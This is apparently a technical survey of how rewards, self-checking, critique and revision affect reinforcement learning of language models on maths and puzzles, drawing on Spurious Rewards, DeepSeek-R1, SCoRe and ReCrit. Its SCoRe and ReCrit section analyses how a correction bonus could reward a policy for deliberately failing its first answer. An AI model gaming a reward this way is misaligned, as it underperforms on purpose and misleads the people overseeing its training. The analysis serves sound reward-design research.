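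Changing the prompt can raise a model's accuracy without any training. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's mathematics model, had to begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python", its accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. It also scored much better when the prompt included meaningless filler text. Telling a model to list its criteria or check its steps changes the prompt as well as the reward, and part of any gain may come from the new wording, which is a good reason to keep the evaluation prompt in the run that ignores the score.

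### Gains under uninformative rewards

Those prompting results come from Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, which has become the standard warning about gains from weak rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on maths questions and changed nothing except the reward. With rewards for correct answers, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 29.1 points. They then tried four substitutes:

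- Majority vote gained 27.1 points. The untrained model answered each question 64 times, and its most common answer served as the answer key.
- Incorrect labels gained 24.1 points. The training set contained only questions on which the majority answer was wrong, and the policy earned a reward for giving that wrong answer.
- Random rewards gained 21.4 points. Each answer had a 50% chance of earning a reward, whatever it said.
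- The format reward gained 13.8 points. Any answer inside the box that marks a final result earned the reward.

The majority vote is self-evaluation by a snapshot of the model. Training on it raised the score 27.1 points from the starting point, but rewarding answers by coin toss raised it 21.4, which leaves about 5.7 points attributable to the information in the votes. This subtraction is rough because it assumes that the two effects add up. A paper that reported only the majority-vote run would have overstated the contribution of the model's judgement several times over.

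The same rewards did much less for models from other developers.

| Model | MATH-500 before training | Effect of the spurious rewards | Answers containing code | Change with the Python prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | +13.8 to +24.1 points | 65.0% | +15.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | Clear gains from format and incorrect rewards | 92.2% | −19.4 points |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0% | Roughly flat | None | −1.2 points |
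| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 21.4% | Flat or worse | 98.0% | −2.8 points |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | Little gain, or worse | None | −21.6 points |

Shao and colleagues attribute the pattern to habits the models learned in pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code while solving a problem, though it can't run the code, and it is more accurate when it writes code. Random rewards raised the frequency of code from 65% to as much as 95.6%. On average across the rewards they analysed, 58.3% of the gain came from questions where the model switched from plain language to code. The format reward stopped helping this model when it was given only for answers without the word "python". The incorrect-label reward still helped on MATH-500 under the same restriction, so writing code cannot explain all of the gains.

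Random rewards can raise accuracy steadily even though GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which gives right and wrong answers the same expected advantage of zero. Shao and colleagues, in a revised version of their paper from February 2026, attribute the rise to clipping, which caps how far a single round of training can move a token's probability. With a 20% cap, a token with a probability of 0.9 can fall to its floor of 0.72 but can never reach its ceiling of 1.08. A token with a probability of 0.1 can reach both its floor of 0.08 and its ceiling of 0.12. The cap therefore restrains falls more than rises for tokens the model already favours, so random updates tend to reinforce what the model already does. When Shao and colleagues removed the clipping, the steady rise disappeared, and accuracy went up or down depending on the random seed.

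Later work disputes nearly every part of this, beginning with the size of the gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that *Spurious Rewards* and several similar papers used baselines that were too low, because simple standard prompts get better results from the untrained models. A Graphcore Research blog post, also titled *Spurious Rewards*, puts the disputed baseline at 64.3% instead of 49.4%. With that baseline, the random-reward gain would shrink from 21.4 points to about 6.5. Chandak and colleagues concede that the comparison is not fully fair, because some of the higher baselines use worked examples in the prompt.

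Another explanation is contamination, meaning that the model may have seen the test questions in pretraining and further training could help it recall the answers. Gupta and Joshi report that when given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The results of Shao and colleagues fit this explanation fairly well. On AIME 2025, a competition written after the models' training data ended, rewards other than the correct one changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

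*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) accepts that the Qwen models may be contaminated but says its own training questions are not among the models' listed sources. That doesn't rule out contamination of the test questions. The paper also rejects the clipping account. It argues that random rewards do less harm to a stronger model because it writes fewer wrong answers for them to reinforce by accident.

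In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) present evidence that none of these explanations is complete on its own. They tested checkpoints of OLMo2-7B, saved at different points in its original training, on newly generated maths problems that no model could have memorised. Some runs with random rewards still produced large gains. They then trained two checkpoints on identical stored answers with identical random rewards, 16 times each. When the later checkpoint had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. Both learned from the same answers, so the difference must come from the checkpoints themselves and not from the number of wrong answers rewarded by accident.

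Results in this experiment varied widely between runs. With answers written by the earlier checkpoint, the later checkpoint went from 13.5% to 80% in its best run, but its average gain over 16 runs was only 4.5 points, so the other 15 runs must have gained about 0.4 points on average. A researcher who ran only one seed would most likely have seen little or no gain, but could by luck have seen a very large one.

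Uninformative rewards have done best on Qwen models, and the mechanism is still unsettled. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, so most of the evidence on unusual rewards comes from this family. Whatever the mechanism, any study of an unusual reward needs a control run with an uninformative reward on the same model and task.

In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) had a small Qwen model invent its own problems and rewarded it for agreeing with the majority of its answers. Accuracy rose from 79.1% to 94.8% on three-digit multiplication and from 44% to 60% on linear equations. As a control, they rewarded format alone, which raised accuracy to 82.6% and 55.3%, or about a fifth of the gain on multiplication and about 70% of the gain on equations. The evidence that rewarding agreement improved accuracy is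 therefore much stronger for multiplication, even though the raw gains were almost the same.

### What a paper has to report

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol for automatic rewards in general. Several of the items below come from it, and the rest follow from the problems above. To make the causal effect of self-evaluation readable, a paper should give:

- the full reward formula, with the weight and range of every term and the point at which normalisation happens
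- the variances and covariances of the terms within groups, at several points in training, and the fraction of groups in which the external check gives every answer the same score
- the weights that produced each evaluation, the schedule for refreshing them, and the prompt that the judge received
- the judge's rates of false acceptance and false rejection, measured on the policy's own outputs at the start and at the end of training
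- an external score next to the training reward throughout the run
- a run in which the policy evaluates itself with the same prompt but the score does not enter the reward
- a run with the self-grades shuffled within each group or, failing that, runs with random and format-only rewards
- the untrained model's score under a good simple prompt, and the same evaluation prompt before and after training
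- the tokens spent on judging, and what an outcome-only run achieves with the same total compute
- several seeds for every condition, with the spread of results and not only the best run
- results for more than one model family, on at least one test written after the models' training data ended

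## Instruction tuning and outcome-only reinforcement learning

Self-evaluation has no share of the reward in instruction tuning or outcome-only reinforcement learning. Instruction tuning uses no reward. In outcome-only reinforcement learning, the reward depends only on an external check of the final result, so any self-grade has zero weight and zero nominal and effective shares. The model's judgement can still affect training when the model selects examples for instruction tuning or checks its own work within an answer that reinforcement learning rewards.

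### Examples picked by the model

Writing examples for instruction tuning by hand is slow, but the web has plenty of text that would make a good response if someone supplied the question. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) had a language model supply the questions and then choose which question-and-response pairs to learn from. They used Meta's LLaMA models and started with 3,200 pairs written by people.

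1. They fine-tuned one copy of the base model on those pairs in reverse, so that it learned to predict the instruction from the response.
2. This backward model read 502,133 passages from a web crawl and wrote an instruction for each. For a passage about Asscher and baguette cuts, it wrote a request for a list of the most popular diamond cuts of the Art Deco era.
3. A second copy, fine-tuned on the 3,200 pairs in the usual direction, rated every new pair on a five-point scale.
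4. They trained a new model on the highest-rated pairs plus the original 3,200, had it rate all the pairs again, and trained the final model on the second selection.

The second selection contained 41,821 pairs with a score of at least 4.5, about 8% of the candidates. Together with the human-written pairs this makes about 45,000 examples, so roughly 93% of the final model's instruction data had passed a rating by its predecessor. The loss is the usual one for instruction tuning, but we can write the filter into it:

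$$-\sum_i \mathbf{1}[a_i \geq 4.5]\, \log \pi(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Here $a_i$ is the rating of pair $i$, and the bracketed term is 1 if the pair passes and 0 if it doesn't. The rating therefore acts as an implicit reward of 1 or 0.

This differs slightly from a model grading its own answers, because people wrote the responses, and the backward model, which was trained from the same base model as the rater, wrote the instructions. If the rater had written the responses itself, the filter would be self-evaluation in the full sense.

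Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of filtered and unfiltered pairs, and had GPT-4 compare the models' answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The models improved steadily as they were trained on more pairs rated 4.5 or higher, but not when they were given more unfiltered pairs.

The raters were not very good, though. Li and colleagues tested them on 250 pairs. One of the researchers had labelled the pairs by hand and marked about 50 as high quality. Li and colleagues also trained a small model on 100 of each rater's picks.

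| Rater | Picks that were good | Good pairs found | Win rate after training on 100 picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 44% | 9% | 35.7% (± 3.0) |
| Second model | 52% | 44% | 37.7% (± 3.1) |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 92% | 41.0% (± 3.1) |

Choosing at random would have given 20% in the first column, so even the first model did better than chance. With half a million candidates, a filter can miss most of the good pairs and still find enough. But these figures can't establish that a better rater trains a better model, because the first rater picked only about ten pairs from the test set, and the 5.3-point gap between its win rate and GPT-4's has a standard error of about four points.

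It is also unclear what the ratings measure. The instructions in the selected pairs average 115 characters, compared with 352 for all candidates and 148 for the human-written ones. Part of the benefit may come from dropping long and rambling instructions, which a length limit could also do.

### Examples picked by an answer key

When a task has a known answer, a program can filter solutions without a model judging them. In rejection sampling against a reference, the policy writes several solutions, the program keeps those whose final answer matches the reference, and the developers fine-tune on them. For example, the £80 coat whose price rises by 25% and then falls by 25% ends up at £75. If the policy writes sixteen solutions, ten ending in £80 and six in £75, the program keeps the six. If the policy judged its own solutions instead, it would probably keep many of the ten, since £80 is the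 answer it usually gives.

The policy writes all the training text here, but the selection involves no self-evaluation. In instruction backtranslation, people wrote the responses and a model selected among them. So to tell whether a dataset depends on a model's judgement, we need to know how the developers chose the examples as well as who wrote them.

The program checks only the final answer, so it keeps a solution in which two mistakes cancel out and one with a pointless digression. It also keeps a solution in which the policy writes £80, then writes that the second 25% applies to £100 and changes its answer to £75. Fine-tuning on that solution trains the policy, by imitation, to check its work, though the developers selected the solution only for its final answer, £75.

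### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero reward

Outcome-only reinforcement learning uses the answer key at every step of training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a particularly clean example because DeepSeek's researchers trained it directly from the base model, with no instruction tuning first. As *DeepSeek-R1* explains, they thought that human-written responses often leave out reflection and verification, so imitating them might keep the model from finding better ways to reason. The reward was

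$$R = R_{\text{accuracy}} + R_{\text{format}},$$

with equal weight on the two terms. The accuracy term comes from reference answers for mathematics and from test cases for code. The format term rewards the policy for putting its reasoning between a pair of tags. The prompt told the policy to reason first and answer second, and the researchers deliberately left out any advice on how to reason.

Neither term rewards checking, so a self-check can earn credit only through the final answer.

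A reward can also depend on the content of the reasoning without involving self-evaluation. R1-Zero tended to mix English and Chinese, so R1's reward included a term equal to the proportion of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. The term changes how the policy reasons, but computing it only requires counting words.

During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses became much longer and contained more reflection and more alternative approaches. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became more common. In the best-known example of this reflection, the model stops partway through some algebra, writes "an aha moment I can flag here", and starts again from the original equation. DeepSeek's researchers present this as behaviour that reinforcement learning brought out without anyone teaching it.

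### How a self-check earns credit

Pan and colleagues describe an outcome reward as zero at every token except the last. GRPO then applies one advantage to the whole response, so every token in a correct response, including those in a self-check, gets the same positive advantage.

Suppose eight of the sixteen solutions in a group contain a check. Six of those eight are correct, compared with two of the eight without a check. Half the group is correct, so each correct solution has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The solutions with a check have an average advantage of +0.5 and those without have −0.5, so training makes checks more common. If four solutions of each kind had been correct, both averages would have been zero.

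We can make this more general with a simplified model. Say that the policy has reached a point in its answer where it starts a check with probability $p$. From there, it succeeds with probability $s_1$ if it checks and $s_0$ if it doesn't. The expected reward is $J = p s_1 + (1-p) s_0$. If $p$ is the logistic function of a number $z$ that training can adjust, then

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = p(1-p)(s_1 - s_0).$$

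The average update towards checking is proportional to the difference that checking makes to the success rate. A check that never affects the answer is not reinforced on average, although in a small group it can easily be reinforced by chance because it appears in solutions that were correct anyway. The update is also proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the policy already checks. This factor is 0.25 when the policy checks half the time and about 0.001 when it checks once in a thousand answers. Reinforcement learning would therefore be very slow to develop a useful habit that the base model hardly ever shows.

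Unlike some self-refinement methods, the reward does not require a second attempt. It also does not score the check for accuracy, so a wrong check followed by a correct answer earns full credit.

Checks might also multiply for a reason unrelated to their usefulness. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that GRPO divides each response's contribution to the loss by the response's length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 gets −0.002 per token if it is 500 tokens long, but only −0.0002 if it is 5,000. Longer wrong answers therefore get a smaller penalty per token, and repeated checking is one way to lengthen them. Liu and colleagues also trained a small Qwen model with Dr. GRPO, their variant that removes both this division and the division by the standard deviation. Responses then did not keep growing after the reward levelled off, and wrong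 answers became much shorter.

This bias probably explains only part of R1-Zero's long reasoning. On 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, Liu and colleagues found that wrong answers averaged 1,039 characters for the base model and 8,206 for R1-Zero. Correct answers grew by about the same factor, from 621 to 4,965. Dividing by length favours shorter answers when they are correct, so something else must have made the correct answers longer. One possibility is that R1-Zero solves harder questions, which need more work.

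### Were the checks there before reinforcement learning?

R1-Zero became more accurate and more reflective in the same training run, so we can't tell from that run whether one caused the other. We also can't conclude that reinforcement learning created the reflection. Liu and colleagues gave the same 500 questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, and found that it already reflected a fair amount, though less often than R1-Zero. It wrote phrases such as "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking". They counted a reflection only if it was found both by a search for phrases such as "recheck" and "think again" and by GPT-4o-mini reading the response. They left "wait" off the short list of search phrases because it produced too many false positives.

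The pretraining data may explain why. *DeepSeek-R1* says that DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained a significant number of answers generated by OpenAI's models. The mathematics and code in the data also gave the model many examples of worked reasoning.

*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) looks for reflection before any reinforcement learning. The researchers gave a partly trained model a piece of its own reasoning that led to a wrong answer, added the word "Wait,", and let it continue. The model could recognise its mistake, and the researchers observed such reflection consistently over the course of pretraining.

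For the largest models, it is still unclear whether reinforcement learning creates self-verification or makes an existing behaviour more common. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), which traces where models acquire the habit of writing "wait", cites a 2026 report of self-verification emerging under reinforcement learning in a model with around a trillion parameters. But that report doesn't give the base model's rate of self-verification, so the behaviour may already have been present before reinforcement learning.

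### Do the checks cause the gains?

Liu and colleagues also compared the accuracy of R1-Zero's responses with and without reflection. They sampled 100 responses to each question on which the model had reflected at least once in eight attempts. On nearly half of these questions, responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without it.

This is weak evidence against the value of checking. A model may reflect mainly when an attempt is going badly, just as people who see a doctor are on average less healthy than people who don't. Comparing answers to the same question controls for its difficulty but not for trouble in a particular attempt. R1-Zero also gets most MATH questions right, and a check can't raise accuracy on a question the model always answers correctly. Liu and colleagues also note that reflection might help the model explore during training, which their comparison doesn't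 measure.

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by changing the model's habits before training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) began by training two base models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a puzzle in which given numbers must be combined to reach a target. The reward was 1 for a correct answer, plus 0.1 for correct format. Both models started at a similar low level, but after 250 steps of PPO, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%.

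Gandhi and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini count four behaviours in the models' answers:

- *verification*, comparing a result with what the puzzle requires
- *backtracking*, abandoning an approach that isn't working
- *subgoal setting*, breaking the problem into intermediate steps
- *backward chaining*, working back from the target

Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than Llama before training, and its improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking. To test whether the behaviours mattered, the researchers taught Llama some of them before repeating the same reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote solutions in prescribed styles, and they trained Llama on 1,000 examples of one style. In a separate test, they continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical text, chosen and rewritten to contain either the behaviours or as few of them as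 possible.

| Llama's preparation | Result on Countdown after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| None | About 30% |
| Solutions with backtracking, alone or with other behaviours | Large gains, with the best runs matching or exceeding Qwen |
| Solutions with all four behaviours, every final answer wrong | Same as with correct solutions |
| Empty reasoning, or placeholder tokens of matching length | About 30–35% |
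| Mathematical text rich in the behaviours | Comparable to Qwen |
| Mathematical text with few of the behaviours | Limited gains |

The placeholder control shows that extra length alone doesn't help. More surprisingly, Llama learned from 1,000 examples that all ended in wrong answers, yet after reinforcement learning it performed as well as if the examples had been correct. The preparation taught Llama a way of searching rather than the answers, and the reward, which used an answer key, then reinforced the searches that succeeded. An example that ends in a wrong answer can still contain sound checks, such as noticing that a sum comes to 1 when the target is 22.

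This fits the formula above, in which a behaviour that the policy never shows is not reinforced. Examples can teach a model to check its work, but they can also discourage it from doing so, which gives some support to DeepSeek's worry about instruction tuning. When Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen on the empty reasoning, it stopped exploring the behaviours it had shown before.

The evidence is stronger for backtracking than for verification. Backtracking alone was enough for substantial gains, but all five sets of behavioural examples included it, so the experiment never tests verification by itself. When the examples contained all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification and reduced the other two, which suggests verification was also useful.

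Self-checking is also unusually easy in Countdown, because the policy only has to do some arithmetic and compare the result with the target. Its checks can therefore be almost as reliable as a program's. A model reviewing an essay or a long proof has no such simple test. Gandhi and colleagues tested only two small models on this one puzzle, and they expect the useful behaviours to vary by task.

Llama's weakness may have had more than one cause. Liu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the same Llama model on competition mathematics, and its average score over five tests rose from 3.3% to only 6.8%. After further pretraining on a general mathematics dataset, the same reinforcement learning raised the model's score from 6.0% to 14.8%, so mathematical knowledge evidently helped. It probably matters less in Countdown, which needs little more than arithmetic, and each explanation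 could therefore be correct for its own task.

These experiments show that a model's habits before training affect how much it gains from an outcome reward. They don't measure how often a check in a finished model changes the answer. To measure that, researchers could stop the model just before each check, make it answer, and compare that answer with the one it gives when allowed to continue. If the two nearly always agree, most of the checks only restate an answer the model had already reached.

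*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* shows that a model can revise its reasoning after the word "Wait,". But in that experiment the word followed reasoning that was already wrong, so a change could hardly do harm. After correct reasoning, the same prompt might lead the model to abandon a correct answer. The overall value of checking depends on how often the model corrects wrong answers and how often it abandons correct ones.

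Counting verification phrases is a poor substitute for such a test. Later in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just tried combinations until one hit the target. It was still checking, because it had to recognise the right answer to stop, but the count would have fallen.

### When a language model uses the answer key

To grade with an answer key, developers need a way to decide whether an answer matches the reference. A program that only compares text would reject "seventy-five pounds" when the reference is "£75". They can write more rules, or they can give a language model the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer and ask whether the two answers agree.

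An unrelated model's verdict on whether the answer matches the reference is an external check, though it may be wrong. If the policy or a snapshot of it does the matching, the verdict is self-evaluation, because the policy's weights produce it. The reference still limits how much the verdict depends on the policy's judgement. Deciding whether "seventy-five pounds" means £75 leaves almost no room for judgement. But if the question asks why the two 25% changes don't cancel out, and the reference is a paragraph of explanation, the policy has to decide which differences in wording matter. It may then accept an answer with a flaw that it also missed when writing.

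If an earlier version of the policy wrote the reference answers, even a program that checks for an exact text match measures agreement with the policy. The reward then depends on self-evaluation in the same way as a majority-vote reward does.

Developers can estimate the policy's influence on the reward by having a different model regrade a sample of answers against the same reference. If only 10 grades out of 1,000 change, the policy's judgement has little effect on the average reward. Regrading won't reveal mistakes that both models make, though. Even a few changed grades can also matter in GRPO. Suppose all sixteen answers in a group are correct and the policy wrongly rejects one of them. That answer gets an advantage of −3.87 and the other fifteen get +0.26 each. Accurate grading would have given all sixteen an advantage of zero, so the group's reward signal comes entirely from the policy's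 mistake.

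## Self-refinement: critique followed by revision

A self-check inside a single answer shares that answer's reward, so the reward doesn't easily distinguish useful checks from pointless ones. In self-refinement, the model writes an answer, criticises it, and writes a second answer in separate steps, and a program can score both answers. Developers can run this sequence while someone is using the model, which doesn't change the weights, or during training, where the second answer's score can be used to update them.

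### Refinement at the time of use

The best-known version is Self-Refine, which Madaan, Tandon and colleagues introduced in 2023. One model plays every part:

1. It writes an answer to the prompt.
2. It reads the prompt and the answer, and writes feedback on what to fix.
3. It reads all of this and writes a new answer.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the feedback finds nothing left to fix or the loop reaches a set number of rounds.

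Self-Refine doesn't change the model's weights or use a reward. The feedback affects the next answer only because it is in the prompt. Amin and Yildirim (2026) point out in *Self-Review Reinforcement Learning (SRRL) with Cross-Episode Memory and Policy Distillation* that a model that relies on such a loop has to repeat the loop each time someone uses the model. Fine-tuning on the revised answers turns the loop into a training method, as in the first stage of constitutional AI.

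### Does the critique improve the answer?

Suppose a model gets a fraction $a$ of its first answers right. When it revises, it repairs a fraction $c$ of the wrong answers and spoils a fraction $d$ of the right ones. Its accuracy afterwards is

$$a + (1-a)\,c - a\,d,$$

so revision helps only if $c/d$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$. A model that starts at 80% has to be four times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

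Early experiments suggested that models often failed this test on reasoning tasks. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes got worse. It also noted that some earlier successes had used the answer key to decide when to stop revising. A loop that stops this way never revises a correct answer, so $d$ is zero and revision can only help.

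Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati tested GPT-4 on puzzles and planning problems. Accuracy fell when GPT-4 criticised its own answers and rose when a reliable program checked them. Simply asking again after each rejection kept most of the gain. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that re-prompting alone can account for gains credited to critique. For example, if each attempt has an independent 30% chance of being right and a reliable program picks out a correct answer when there is one, two attempts succeed 51% of the time without any critique.

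Those experiments used models from before reinforcement learning on checkable answers became common. A current model's first answer may already include several checks, leaving fewer errors for a separate round to find. Newer results are still fairly unimpressive for models not specially trained to revise. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked three Qwen models science questions, then replied with a stock message that challenged the answer, asked for verification or expressed support, without adding any information about the question. Accuracy changed by between −2.3 and +1.0 points across the three models and three tests.

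The largest of the three, Qwen3-max, did worst on the biomedical test. Its initial accuracy was 51.2%. It then corrected wrong answers on 4.7% of all questions and changed correct answers to wrong ones on 7.0%. In the terms above, $c$ was about 10% and $d$ about 14%. The paper's introduction describes the 7.0% as a share of the initially correct answers, but the reported accuracies are consistent only if it is a share of all questions. Some of the messages push the model to change its answer, so the test measures susceptibility to pressure as well as skill at checking.

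More substantive feedback may work slightly better. Feng and colleagues studied agents that produce spreadsheets, reports and similar files, without changing any weights. Before an agent revised its work, a critic ran up to three checks, such as recomputing a completion rate from the source rows, and told the agent what had failed. On scales of 0 to 100, revision raised the average score by 0.05 points on one benchmark and 1.53 on the other, but both 95% confidence intervals include zero. The agents became more consistent, and the share of tasks on which all three runs passed rose from 45% to 56% on the first benchmark and from 78% to 88% on the second. But the main comparison has no agent that received an extra session without the critique, so it can't separate the effect of the critique from that of re-prompting.

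### Rewarding the second answer

Developers can instead train a model to revise well, using an external check to score the revision. If they simply reward the second answer for being correct, the model can earn the reward by making its first answer as good as possible and repeating it, without learning to revise.

SCoRe, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2024 in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, deals with this in two stages. The first stage rewards the second answer while a strong penalty keeps the first close to what the starting model would have written. The policy can then improve its reward only by revising. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

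$$\alpha\,(r_2 - r_1),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the external scores of the two answers and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Between the answers the policy sees a fixed instruction saying that there may be an error. It writes no separate critique, so any self-evaluation happens within the second answer and earns credit only if that answer is right.

ReCrit, a training method from Xu and colleagues, also puts a stock message between the two answers, but it sets a separate reward for each of the four possible outcomes.

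| First answer → second answer | Score of the second answer alone | With SCoRe's bonus | ReCrit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 + α | 1.0 |
| Right → right | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −α | −1.0 |

The first answer is already fixed when the policy writes its second. Under SCoRe, the reward is then 1 + α higher for a correct second answer than for a wrong one, whether or not the first was correct. Under ReCrit, the difference is 1.1 if the first answer was wrong and 1.6 if it was correct. ReCrit therefore gives a stronger incentive to preserve correct answers than to fix wrong ones, even though its largest reward is for fixing a wrong answer.

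Both schemes reward correcting a wrong answer more than being right both times, which could teach a policy to get the first answer wrong on purpose. Suppose SCoRe credited the first answer with the whole sum, $r_1 + r_2 + \alpha(r_2 - r_1)$. Being right twice would earn 2, and a deliberate mistake followed by a correction would earn 1 + α, which is more if α is above 1. Applying the bonus only to the second answer removes this incentive. Xu and colleagues likewise concentrate the update on the second answer.

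Comparing answers within a group can still penalize correct ones. Suppose two attempts at a question in ReCrit go from wrong to right and two stay right. The rewards are 1.0, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.8, so the two attempts that stayed right have negative advantages. Training then makes their correct second answers less likely.

ReCrit raised average accuracy after the stock message from 38.2% to 51.5% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 45.4% to 55.6% for a 9-billion-parameter one. Training made the smaller model's first answers slightly less accurate on all three tests, so its gain came entirely from the second answer.

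Xu and colleagues also added the method's components one at a time on the larger model. Rewarding only the final answer left accuracy at 45.0%, and distinguishing the four outcomes raised it to 50.1%. Calibrating their rewards and giving more weight to the second answer raised it to 53.0%. The last 2.6 points came from a separate model that reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and picks a final option. Xu and colleagues describe this model as consolidating the answer for scoring, but adding it raised the share of questions repaired from 8.1% to 13.5% and the share spoiled from 1.7% to 4.6%. It is probably solving some of the questions again, since tidying the format alone would hardly change so many answers.

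### Giving the critique its own credit

If the policy writes a separate critique, training needs a number for that text too. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, take the number from the revision. Their policy is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and most of their experiments use critiques from a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. In one variant the policy also criticises itself:

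1. The policy writes a first answer, which an external check scores as $r_0$.
2. The larger model writes a critique, the policy revises its answer in response, and the check scores the revision as $r_1$.
3. The policy writes its own critique of the same first answer, revises in response to that, and the check scores this revision as $\tilde r_1$.

The return for the first answer is

$$R = r_0 + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,(r_1 + \tilde r_1),$$

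where $\gamma$ sets how much the revisions count. A wrong first answer costs a full point here and gains nothing in exchange, so the policy has no reason to fail on purpose.

The self-critique gets a different advantage, $\tilde r_1$ minus the group's average $\tilde r_1$. If three of four self-critiques lead to correct revisions, those three get an advantage of +0.25 and the fourth gets −0.75. The critique's claims about the first answer don't directly affect any of these numbers, so self-evaluation's nominal and effective shares of the reward are both zero. A wrong critique can earn full credit, as can a wrong self-check inside an answer.

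This way of assigning credit is noisy because the critiques in a group are about different first answers. If the first answer was already right, a critique such as "this looks fine" will usually precede a correct revision and earn a positive advantage, while a perceptive critique of a very poor answer may earn a negative one. Training can therefore reinforce a critique partly because the first answer was good.

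Self-Review Reinforcement Learning, Amin and Yildirim's method, avoids most of this problem by reviewing only failures. The policy first attempts a maths question, and a program checks the result against the answer key. If the attempt fails, the policy reads it with a statement that it was incorrect, then writes a review that identifies the error and gives guidelines for solving the problem. It then tries again, seeing only the question and the review. The review's reward is the external score of this second attempt.

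The policy's answers are checked against an answer key, so its self-evaluation consists only of working out why an answer was wrong. Amin and Yildirim leave correct answers alone because reviewing them might teach the policy shortcuts that work only for the question at hand, and because too many second attempts early in training could make learning unstable.

In the experiments, the review starts only if all three first attempts at a question fail. GRPO gets no signal from a group of attempts that all fail. Reviews are presumably rare, because the Qwen model in the study began with a success rate of about 71%. If attempts were independent, all three would fail about 2% of the time, but the true figure must be higher because failures cluster on hard questions.

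### Training the model to do without the critique

A model that has learned to revise still needs a second attempt when someone uses it. Developers usually prefer a better first answer, so both Song and colleagues and Amin and Yildirim train the policy to write the improved answer from the question alone. In self-review, the policy learns to do this by imitating successful second attempts. During training, it also keeps a memory of reviews that led to success, which it can consult when reviewing later failures. It uses neither the reviews nor the memory after training.

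Song and colleagues use a weighted version of the same idea, which they call self-distillation. The weight on a revision is its score minus the average score of the first answers. If a quarter of the first answers in a group are right and the critique helps the policy get every revision right, each revision gets a weight of +0.75. Subtracting the average score of the revisions instead would give each one a weight of zero, and the policy would learn nothing even though the critique worked perfectly. With eight revisions in a group, each with a 95% chance of being right, this would happen about 66% of the time.

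Their other method, feedback modelling, trains the policy to predict the larger model's critiques alongside the usual reinforcement learning. The table gives the accuracy of the first answer after training, with no critique available.

| Task | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO with critique and revision | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
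| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH-500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |

The MATH-500 figures are for training on 17,000 competition problems. Song and colleagues conclude that rewarding revisions in the ordinary way does little for the first answer. The results on three of these tasks support that conclusion, but on Binary Matrix, a puzzle about distances in a grid, ordinary rewards for revisions raised accuracy from 12.5% to 95.0%. The new methods produce large gains on puzzles where the training and test questions are very similar, but gains of only a few points on competition mathematics.

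### Removing or replacing the critique

Song and colleagues tested whether a critique's content matters by replacing the larger model's critique with a one-line verdict on whether the policy's previous answer was correct. They ran the test on Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle about truth-tellers and liars, and on MATH-500. Self-distillation worked considerably better with the full critique. The critique also helped ordinary GRPO overall, although it made little difference to the first answer on Knights and Knaves.

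The content of the critique therefore mattered, but the critic had about thirty times as many parameters as the policy. Such a critic can supply knowledge that the policy lacks, for example by pointing out that one inhabitant's claim about another proves nothing. A policy criticising itself has only its own knowledge, so we can learn little about self-critique from this result.

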